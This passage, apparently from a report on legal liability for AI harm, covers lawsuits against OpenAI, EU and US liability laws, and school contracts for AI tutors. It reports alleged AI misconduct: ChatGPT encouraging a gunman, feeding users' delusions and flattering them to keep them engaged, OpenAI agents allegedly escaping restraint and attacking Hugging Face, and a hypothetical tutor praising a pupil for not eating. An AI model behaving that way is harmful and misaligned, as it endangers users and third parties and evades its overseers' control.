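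This defence does not depend on the terms of use, because US law generally imposes no duty to control a stranger or warn his victims unless there is a special relationship. The classic exception is a 1976 California decision requiring psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens. OpenAI has good reason to resist a comparison with therapists, since it has far more users than any therapist has patients, and many users write about violence in fiction or as a joke. But rejecting the comparison would not answer the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, because a company with no duty to report a customer can still have a duty not to make him more dangerous.

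Two lawsuits over the same deaths may show how much a victim's relationship with the company matters. In August 2025 Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced her son that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". That case is among the coordinated ones. His estate is suing separately in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

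OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to pause or dismiss the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's. He refused in April 2026, writing that there was "doubt that resolution of the state court proceedings will resolve this matter", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he refused partly because the cases involve different harms, suicide in one and violence against another person in the other. The cases also differ because OpenAI can try to rely on its terms of use against the son's estate, but his mother was not a party to his agreement.

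Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a user's suspended ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing on 6 May. A woman had alleged that the user, her former boyfriend, had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. Suspension clauses normally let the provider decide whether to restore an account, but here someone outside the contract persuaded a court to remove that choice temporarily. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for anything.

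### When the developer's own agents cause the harm

A misuse defence requires a user who misused the system, and there may be none in the dispute over a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A public-interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it failed to restrain hundreds of AI agents that it knew were running out of control without proper safeguards. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes the nonprofit's claim that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law".

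If the allegations are right, OpenAI trained the agents and was responsible for supervising them, so it could hardly blame an integrator's instructions or a pupil's prompt. It could, however, question whether the nonprofit is entitled to sue, since the attack was on Hugging Face.

### Deployers and software vendors

Organisations that use AI have had less success blaming the system. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page on its site explained, and it refused to refund the difference.

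Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. In February 2024 it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

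Air Canada also said that the customer could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's site against another. That reasoning would weaken a term telling users to verify every answer, at least where the company itself is the obvious source of the information. The airline cited its contract terms but did not provide the relevant part, so the tribunal never decided whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the company that built the chatbot was not part of the case.

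By the same reasoning, a school whose AI tutor gives the wrong date for an exam could not simply blame the tutor. The school might be able to recover its costs from the firm that sold the tutor, depending on their contract.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies this and argued that US employment law covers the employers who make hiring decisions, not their software supplier.

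In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, the federal judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers using its software, because they had allegedly delegated traditional hiring work to it, including rejecting applicants. She contrasted the software with a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort candidates but which takes no part in the decision. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age claims on behalf of other applicants over 40.

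Judge Lin's reasoning would divide responsibility differently, giving a vendor more of it as customers delegate more decisions to its software. A firm selling a tutor that explains algebra would face little risk of liability, but one selling software that decides which pupils enter the advanced group might be liable alongside the school if a discrimination law covered agents. A contract making the school responsible for every decision would not remove the pupils' claim against the firm, although it could determine whether the school or the firm finally paid.

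### State attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had brought similar claims in June, so courts in nine states may reach different rulings on much the same conduct.

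The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. In the first paragraph of *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), Florida's Attorney General refers to the company's page on parental controls and responds, "Not so." The states cite dangerous medical advice, help with violence and suicide, and models that flatter users to keep them engaged. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent or adequate steps to find out which users were children. Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, and the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack.

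Users' waivers do not bind the states, which never agreed to them and are enforcing their own laws. The US Supreme Court similarly held in 2002 that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing his employer, the restaurant chain Waffle House. A merger clause also cannot prevent a state from arguing that an advertisement was deceptive. OpenAI can still use its terms as evidence that it told people about the product's limits, but this will probably help less if a reassuring statement was prominent and the warning was in a document that few people open.

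Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. Penalties normally go to the state, so even a large one might not compensate any injured family. The developer would still bear a cost that its consumer terms cannot shift to users. Meta paid $942 million after a similar campaign, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), though 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta.

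OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the entire industry. Saying that no system can be perfect is a reasonable answer to a claim that the product should never fail, but a weaker answer to a claim that the company promised more safety than it delivered.

### What the courts have and have not decided

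| Argument about who answers for harm | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot, and not the company using it, answers for its statements | Rejected in *Moffatt*, after a full decision by a small-claims tribunal |
| A vendor can be liable as its customers' agent | Accepted in *Mobley* as a basis for continuing the case |
| A chatbot can be a product, and a model supplier can be a component maker | Accepted in *Garcia* at an early stage, before the settlement |
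| ChatGPT is a service, outside strict product liability | Awaiting a decision in the coordinated California cases |
| A user's breach of the terms excuses the developer | Raised in *Raine*, with no reported ruling |
| Waivers and damages caps apply when a chatbot user dies | Not reached in the cases above |
| A developer owes a duty to strangers whom a user attacks | Disputed in the Florida State University case, with no reported ruling |
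| A developer is liable for failing to restrain its own agents | Alleged in the Hugging Face suit, with no reported ruling |

Only the first entry is a final decision on the facts, and it concerned a few hundred dollars. None of these rulings divides the blame for one injury among a developer, an integrator and a school. The court in *Garcia* came closest by keeping both the app's maker and Google in the case, but the parties settled before a jury could assign either defendant a share of the blame.

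## Statutes that decide who pays for harm

California courts have not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A legislature can settle that question in one sentence, as the European Union has done. Statutes on AI harm differ mainly in whom they make liable, whether the injured person has to prove carelessness, whether a contract can change the result, and who bears the loss when one company cannot pay.

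### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Lawmakers recently corrected that date by one day, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An AI homework tutor already on sale in October 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later change is big enough that the law treats it as a new product.

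Liability under the directive is strict, but an injured person must still show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that the law requires or the public can rightly expect. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a laptop or in the cloud, and whether or not the customer pays. India's consumer law, by contrast, excludes free services, which may leave out people hurt by a free chatbot, according to Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Consumer Rights in India*.

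The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If the tutor firm builds a volunteer's code into its product and a defect in that code causes harm, the firm is liable rather than the volunteer. It is less clear how courts will treat a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services.

Information is not a product either, and AI companies are likely to use this in their defence. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice heard the case of an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have printed minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a harmful reply is also just bad advice.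 The pupil's lawyers could again blame the model's design instead of its words, which is easier because companies are expected under the directive to design software so that it does not behave dangerously.

### Which organisations count as manufacturers

The tutor firm is the tutor's manufacturer and is liable for defects in any part of it, including parts the firm bought. The model's developer is probably a component manufacturer, since a component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work. The developer is liable if the model was defective and made the tutor defective. It has a defence if the fault lies in the tutor's design or in the firm's instructions to the developer.

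If the developer is outside the EU, the pupil can also claim against the importer or the developer's authorised representative. A shop that merely resold the tutor is liable only if no liable company in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request.

A school that only uses the tutor is not a manufacturer. It could become one if it puts its own name on the tutor, or if it substantially modifies the tutor outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one. Whoever made the modification can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part it did not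 modify.

The directive treats a change as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised it or consented to it. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own servers would therefore find it hard to argue that the changes were outside its control. A developer whose weights anyone can download has a better argument, because making a change technically possible does not amount to consent, though a licence that expressly permits modification might.

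A company that keeps control of its product after the sale also stays liable for longer. A kettle maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. A company that can still update its software cannot use that defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the developer replaces the tutor's model over half-term and the new model handles distress worse, the developer is liable for the new model too.

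### What the injured person has to prove

The pupil must prove that the tutor was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. This would be difficult with only a chat log, so the directive lets the court order the companies to disclose relevant evidence they have once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. That evidence could include the developer's tests of long conversations. If a company does not comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.

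Even with the documents, she may struggle to show how a neural network produced a particular reply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example and adds that she need not explain how the system works. The companies can still rebut the presumption, perhaps with evidence that she had been ill for months before she typed anything about food.

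The directive leaves less room for a misuse defence than the companies' terms suggest. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes the predictable behaviour of children, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The user's own fault can reduce her compensation, even to nothing, but a third party's fault cannot. The companies therefore could not reduce the pupil's compensation on the grounds that the teacher who reviewed the school's logs was on sick leave.

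A company can also avoid liability if the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the defect. The tutor's developer could not use this defence because its own tests had found the weakness. A developer that had never looked for the weakness could not use the defence either if published research had already described the problem.

### Contracts and companies that cannot pay

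Under the directive, neither a contract nor a cap in national law can limit what a company owes an injured person. A $100 limit in a chatbot's terms of use would have no effect on an injured person's claim.

This ban protects only the injured person. Companies can still agree on who finally pays, so an indemnity in the API terms may remain enforceable, subject to national law. Under a special protection in the directive, a small firm that supplies a software component can agree with its customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement from it. This does not help the twelve-person tutor firm against the model's developer, because the tutor firm is the customer.

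Companies that are liable for the same harm are jointly and severally liable. If one is bankrupt, the others bear its share and the pupil still receives full compensation. If all are bankrupt, she may get nothing. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a school could not use it to recover the cost of replacing a faulty AI tutor. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It excludes data used for work and property used only for work. Whether an injured person also gets money for pain and suffering depends on national law. They have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible.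 The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify for compensation under the directive on their own. The bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive would not make a company repay such losses. A pupil who misses a university place because an AI grader misread her essay would also have no claim. The classmate mocked by another pupil using the tutor would have a claim only if the humiliation led to a recognised illness.

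Lawmakers justified strict liability as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, objected to extending it to software. The burden may be heaviest for the smallest firms. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian communications professional about to release an app, argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the new rules matter more than the AI Act to small businesses that build their own software. A twelve-person firm can owe compensation no matter how careful it is, so it will probably need insurance.

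### Twenty-seven national laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. With fewer than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Januschewsky reports that Germany followed, with parliament passing a new law on 8 October and the government publishing it on 27 October, but that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December.

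An injured person can lose her claim if her country is late in putting an EU directive into national law, because she normally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until it does. The pupil might then have to use the old rules, which courts would read in line with the directive as far as they could, or sue the state for its delay.

The national laws will also differ slightly. Finland will keep holding companies liable for defects that nobody could have discovered, while Germany generally does not. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may help claimants benefit from the presumptions about proof. Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, and courts may have to decide.

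### The AI liability directive that the EU withdrew

A pupil seeking compensation from her school would normally have to prove carelessness under national law, and the new directive does not help her do so. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It could also have helped with claims for losses such as discrimination, where national law compensates them.

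The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was still arguing about the withdrawal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called it "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation. Her answer is incomplete, because the AI Act does not settle who compensates injured people.

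Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a new law that also covers the development and testing of AI. The product liability directive would be of little use at those stages, since a company can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it, both because of that defence and because companies cannot claim compensation under it.

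### Two opposite bills in the US Congress

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Injured people could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. They could also sue without proving carelessness if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable like a developer only if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it.

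The bill would stop developers from using their contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. That goes further than the EU's ban, which does not cover contracts between companies. Foreign developers would have to name a US agent to receive lawsuits.

Supporters want to settle whether AI is a product or a service and give developers a reason to find dangers before launch. Developers can object that they sell one model for thousands of purposes and cannot foresee them all. This objection is somewhat persuasive for uses that nobody expected, but not for a chatbot's replies to unhappy teenagers, because developers already test those.

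Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed nearly the reverse in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or engineers use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how it built and tested the model and how the model should behave, and tell professionals about the model's known limits and failures. It would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

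The reasoning is that professionals already owe their clients a duty of care and have the training to check an answer. That works for a structural engineer who can redo a calculation, but less well for a doctor who has four minutes per patient and a system that is right 99 times out of 100, because she cannot tell from a published failure rate which answer is wrong. If the doctor was reasonably careful and the developer had disclosed enough, the patient could bear the loss alone.

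The RISE Act would do little to protect the AI tutor's developer from liability, because the pupil uses the product directly rather than through a professional. The Act could do more for a chatbot's developer if a licensed school psychologist used the chatbot to assess the pupil.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, lapses and needs a new introduction.

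### Colorado's retreat and California's narrow rule

Colorado tried to prevent harm by dividing duties between developers and deployers. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required both to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating unlawfully in important decisions, including those about education. Developers had to tell deployers about known risks, and deployers had to assess the system's impact and offer people an appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected applicant could not use it to sue.

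None of these duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed the law with reservations, and companies complained about its cost and vagueness. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and relies instead on documentation from developers and on notices, explanations and human review from deployers. Businesses get clearer instructions, but people who receive an explanation have to recognise any discrimination in it themselves, which the older law was meant to spare them.

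California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, changes much less. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out arguing that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, a position that a Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Supporters wanted to prevent companies from escaping liability as their systems act more independently. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another person or company, so the tutor firm could still blame the developer, the school or the pupil.

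### Duties that do not depend on customers

Three states have laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

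A developer has these duties whoever its customers are, even if it has none, and it cannot transfer them to an integrator by contract. This makes sense for dangers that originate in the model, such as help with building a biological weapon, because a tutoring firm that uses the model could not detect or fix them. Because the duties govern conduct, they also apply before anyone is hurt, which matters when a disaster could cost more than any company can pay.

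Opponents prefer one national rule to many state ones, and some object to regulating models by size. Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of the second objection when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill, in 2024, writing that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The tutor is an example of the problem he described. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so harm that put one pupil in hospital would probably not even have to be reported. These laws and the liability statutes deal with different problems, and a state could sensibly have both.

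| Law | Who is liable | Standard | Effect of contracts | If one party cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Makers of products and components | A defect, without proof of carelessness | None against the injured person; companies can divide the bill | Other liable companies owe the full amount |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Developers, and deployers that modify or misuse a system | Carelessness, or a dangerous defect | Developers could not unreasonably limit liability in deployer contracts | A US agent makes foreign developers easier to sue |
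| RISE Act (bill) | Mainly the professional, if the developer disclosed enough | The professional's usual duty of care | The protection would not depend on a contract | The client may bear the loss |
| California AB 316 | Whoever is liable under existing law | Existing law, without the "autonomous AI" defence | As under existing law | As under existing law |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers, to the state | Breach of a listed duty | Does not replace the statutory duties | Provides no compensation fund |
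| Frontier-safety laws | Large developers, to the state | Breach of a listed duty | Cannot transfer the duty | Provide no compensation fund |

### Who pays for the tutor's reply

Suppose the tutor goes on sale in an EU country in January 2027, after that country has adopted the new rules. It praises the fifteen-year-old for not eating, and her losses come to €200,000. The firm that sells the tutor has €50,000 and no insurance.

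The pupil can claim the full €200,000 from the developer, because its model missed signs of distress and so made the tutor defective. The school owes nothing under the directive, although she could sue it separately for careless supervision. The developer then seeks repayment from the firm. If the indemnity in the API terms is valid, the firm owes the full €200,000 but has only €50,000, so it pays that and closes, and the developer loses €150,000. If there is no indemnity and a court splits the liability equally, the firm owes €100,000 but can still pay only €50,000, so the developer again loses €150,000.

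The pupil recovers less if the model was sound and the firm's instructions caused the reply, because the developer can then use the component maker's defence, leaving only the firm liable. She receives €50,000 and bears the other €150,000 herself, unless her country has a compensation scheme. Joint liability protects her only when a company that can pay is also liable under the directive.

If the school were in the United States, with losses of $200,000, and Congress had passed the AI LEAD Act, the developer could again owe the full amount for a defective model. It had warned its customers about the weakness in technical documentation, but that warning never reached the pupil. The firm would probably count as a developer too, since it designed the tutor. The biggest difference concerns the indemnity in their contract. A court might find that it unreasonably limits the developer's liability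 and refuse to enforce it, so the developer could recover nothing from the firm under it.

The school would again owe nothing under the statute if it had only bought the tutor and switched it on. But if a school technician had removed a filter that caught messages about self-starvation, and that filter would have stopped the reply, the school could be liable as though it had developed the tutor.

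## What schools take on when they deploy AI

A school that only buys an AI homework tutor and switches it on would rarely have to pay for the tutor's defects under the product liability statutes. But the school still has to obtain consent, accept the contract, check the product, tell staff what they may do with it and review what it produces.

| Step | Who could do it most cheaply | What a typical US school district can do |
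|---|---|---|
| Get parents' consent | The company explains what data it collects, and the school contacts parents | Send forms home, but not explain data practices that nobody has described to it |
| Accept the contract | One body negotiating for many districts | Sign or refuse, but rarely rewrite the terms |
| Check the product before buying | The developer tests the model, the vendor tests the product, and a shared body verifies the results | Ask questions and read certificates |
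| Set a staff policy | The school | Decide which uses to allow, and block the rest |
| Review outputs | Software finds the worrying cases and a teacher judges them | Read a small share of what pupils see |

### Parental consent and the Edmodo case

Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a company that runs an online service for children under 13 must tell parents what data it collects and obtain their consent. A school can consent on parents' behalf, but only if the company has explained its practices to the school and uses the data purely for education. The school knows the pupils' ages and has their parents' addresses, so it makes sense for the school to send out the consent forms, but it cannot write them without the company's help.

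Edmodo, a Californian company, ran virtual classrooms where teachers could set quizzes and host discussions. By its own estimate, about 600,000 children under 13 used the platform in 2020. Its terms of service made schools and teachers "solely responsible for complying with COPPA". This statement was near the bottom of the second page of the terms, which teachers did not have to open. The terms referred teachers to a sample permission slip but, according to the complaint, did not link to one.

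In May 2023 the US Justice Department sued Edmodo on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that Edmodo had broken the COPPA Rule, partly by using children's data for advertising, which no school could have authorised. It also alleged that Edmodo had acted unfairly by giving schools and teachers confusing and inaccurate information while leaving them to obtain parents' consent. This was the agency's first unfairness claim over a company's dealings with schools.

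Edmodo settled under an order that set a $6 million penalty but suspended it because the company, which had already closed its US business, could not pay. Edmodo also had to delete any algorithms it had built from data collected without proper consent. If it reopens in the US, it may not use schools as intermediaries for parental consent or collect more data than an activity reasonably needs.

The case has limits as a precedent. No judge ruled on the unfairness claim after hearing it contested, the order binds only Edmodo, and the dispute was about data, not harmful answers. The missing links also made it an easy case. But in guidance for other companies, the FTC drew the general lesson that legal responsibility for COPPA "remains with the ed tech operator". On this view, a vendor can ask a school to collect forms but is still responsible if the school does it badly.

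In December 2023, the FTC proposed writing the conditions for school consent into the COPPA Rule. It left them out of the final 2025 amendments because the Education Department was planning changes to its own student privacy regulations. What a school may consent to therefore still depends mainly on FTC guidance, which a later commission could change more easily than a rule. The amended rule does bar companies from keeping children's data indefinitely, and most of them had to comply by April 2026.

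### Contracts that teachers accept for their schools

A teacher can bring an AI product into a school without the school buying anything. Under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for Teachers, she guarantees that her school has authorised her to accept the terms on its behalf. In May 2025, MagicSchool's terms of service required a similar guarantee from educators. A teacher may not know whether she has that authority.

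Under OpenAI's terms for teachers, as under its consumer terms, a teacher must check every output and must not use one to make an educational decision about a person. But the teacher terms also list "learning assessment" as a permitted use. A teacher who asks for comments on a pupil's essay and then gives the essay a mark may be following one clause and breaking the other. OpenAI also keeps the liability cap from its consumer terms.

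The school also has duties under these terms, including giving any notices and getting any permissions that the law requires. The US law on school records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), lets a school share records with a contractor without asking parents if, among other conditions, the school directly controls how the contractor uses them. OpenAI's *Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2025) accordingly puts the company's use of student data under the customer's "direct control and supervision". A district can decide what to upload and ask for deletion, but it has no practical means of supervising what happens inside OpenAI's systems.

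The question of authority arose in July 2026, when Anthropic launched a free version of Claude for individual teachers. Joe Phillips, who works in school technology, explained his district's response in *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District*. He wrote that the launch materials encouraged teachers to work with assessment data and attendance records, and mentioned notes from meetings about pupils' special education plans. A teacher could therefore disclose protected records while believing she was using the product as Anthropic intended. The district would then have to find out who had uploaded what, get it deleted and possibly inform parents. Phillips says his district handles such cases like a data breach.

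On 28 August Anthropic rewrote the examples to use de-identified data. A note at the foot of its *Claude for Teachers* announcement now explains that "using identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district". The product's help page calls a teacher with an individual account the "Controller" of the data, a term from privacy law for whoever decides how to use it, but tells her to leave out identifiable student information unless her school or district has authorised her to make that decision.

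The same day, Anthropic introduced a version for whole districts, in which an administrator accepts the terms once and manages everyone's accounts (Anthropic, *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, 2026). Phillips had argued that this version should have come first. Launching it first would have required little of Anthropic beyond a delay of a few weeks, whereas each district had to find and deal with the individual accounts separately.

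The district version settles who has authority but leaves many of the risks with the school. Under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, the customer decides when an output needs human review. Like Anthropic's business customers, it must also cover claims over its inputs or breaches of the usage policy. This obligation has no cap, but it excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's misconduct or breach of contract. Anthropic's ordinary liability has the same limit as OpenAI's, so a school on the free plan could recover at most $100. Anthropic promises to cover copyright claims only for paid use.

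Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) exempts public schools from the arbitration clause and from their promise to indemnify Anthropic where state law prohibits those terms. A teacher who signed up on her own does not get these protections, although she is the party least able to pay a claim.

### What a purchasing office can catch

In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed. The superintendent promised it would personalise education to a degree never seen before. The district shelved Ed in June, after spending nearly $3 million, because its maker, the startup AllHere, had laid off more than half its staff. According to a news summary from Policy Analysis for California Education, a research centre at Stanford, the district would not say how many people had used the chatbot.

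Testing the chatbot more thoroughly would not have kept its maker, AllHere, in business. Checking the company's finances might have helped, but AllHere seems to have fooled professional investors too. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, alleging that she had inflated the company's revenue and falsely claimed some school systems as customers.

San Diego school board members approved a contract for teaching materials without knowing that it included an AI tool that graded pupils' writing. Even a careful review of AI purchases would have missed the tool, because nobody had identified the contract as an AI purchase. The vendor could have prevented the problem by disclosing the tool in one prominent sentence in the contract. Alix Gallagher, who works at the Stanford centre, thought the same thing had probably happened in other districts. She called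 it "close to impossible" for districts to keep up, especially small ones with no staff to spare.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* reaches a similar view. Thousands of districts negotiate separately with vendors that know far more than they do. The districts use purchasing procedures designed for conventional software, which rarely require anyone to examine a product's training data or its accuracy for different groups of pupils. Neither Gallagher nor the memo counts the districts that lack the capacity, so this is expert judgement. However, the two Californian cases involved some of the largest districts in the country, and smaller ones are unlikely to do better.

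The Federation wants states to supply checklists, model contract clauses and technical help. Its model clauses include the right to an independent audit and to end the contract if the product fails badly. Each district would still have to complete and publish an impact assessment covering error rates, appeals and data security before using AI for grading, discipline or similar decisions. A good template would shorten that work, but the district would still copy most of the technical answers from the vendor unless the state paid for independent tests.

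Districts have begun to pool some of the legal work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more US school districts* announces a single data privacy agreement covering 16 states, which districts there can compare with their own requirements. The agreement concerns privacy, so a district could approve it without learning how the chatbot responds to a pupil who has stopped eating.

Lawyers can also help a school pass the risk on to parents. Fagen Friedman & Fulfrost, a law firm for Californian schools, sensibly advises districts in its *Safety Review of AI Tools in Education* (2026) to ask for notice when a vendor changes its terms to allow for AI, and to find out whether the software detects threats that pupils make against themselves or others. It also lists a "school district liability waiver" among the key parts of a parental consent form. A parent who signs such a waiver accepts a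 risk that she is even less able to investigate than the district was.

### The Microsoft agreement

On 7 September 2026, Microsoft signed an agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training body. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, created the academy in a $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft was the first of the three companies to accept the academy's standard. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union was still negotiating with the other two.

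The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) gives Microsoft many tasks that districts struggle with. The company must publish its products' known limitations and failure modes, evaluate its safeguards for conversations about self-harm, and let schools turn products off by age or year group. It may not train AI models on data from pupils or teachers, except to improve safety tools such as a self-harm detector. The standard also bans features that simulate friendship and prohibits agents from acting on a pupil's behalf outside Microsoft's systems unless an administrator has enabled this.

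Microsoft must also hold several independent security and privacy certifications, show the academy its audit reports, and tell a school about a suspected data breach within 72 hours. It does not yet have the certification for managing AI systems, but aims to get it by the end of 2027, about eight months before the agreement's two-year term ends.

A district that writes these protections into its own contract can enforce them by seeking damages, or by ending the contract if Microsoft does not repair a serious breach. The academy can remove Microsoft from the standard and announce the removal. But it cannot remove the company merely because a repair is unfinished if Microsoft is working on it diligently, and the agreement sets no fixed deadline for finishing. In an emergency, the academy or a district can go straight to court to stop continuing harm.

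The largest gap is that a district has to ask for the standards. Sparks reported that they would apply to existing contracts from 1 November, but the signed text only requires Microsoft to make them available on request, within 90 days. A small district with nobody to read contracts may never ask. The standards also exclude general-purpose products such as search and office software, even when schools license them, so a pupil who gets essay help from an assistant inside a word processor may have none of these protections.

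If a district or a pupil sues the academy or the union over a Microsoft education product, Microsoft has promised to defend the case and pay the damages. It makes no such promise to districts, although they are much more likely to be sued. Schools must also obtain any parental consent required for children under 13 when Microsoft only processes data on their behalf. This resembles the task in the Edmodo case, with the important difference that Microsoft has agreed to explain its practices and not to use the data for advertising.

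Microsoft can withdraw on 60 days' notice. If it does, terms that a district has already put into its own contract should still apply, so districts have good reason to ask for them early.

### Standards for suppliers and guidance for schools

In January 2025, England's Department for Education published safety expectations for suppliers of generative AI products used in schools, and a year later it expanded them to cover matters such as mental health and manipulation. Products should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, however long, and alert school staff when a pupil discloses that she may be at risk. Both points match the homework tutor's failures, since the model missed distress in long conversations and the integrator dropped the planned alert.

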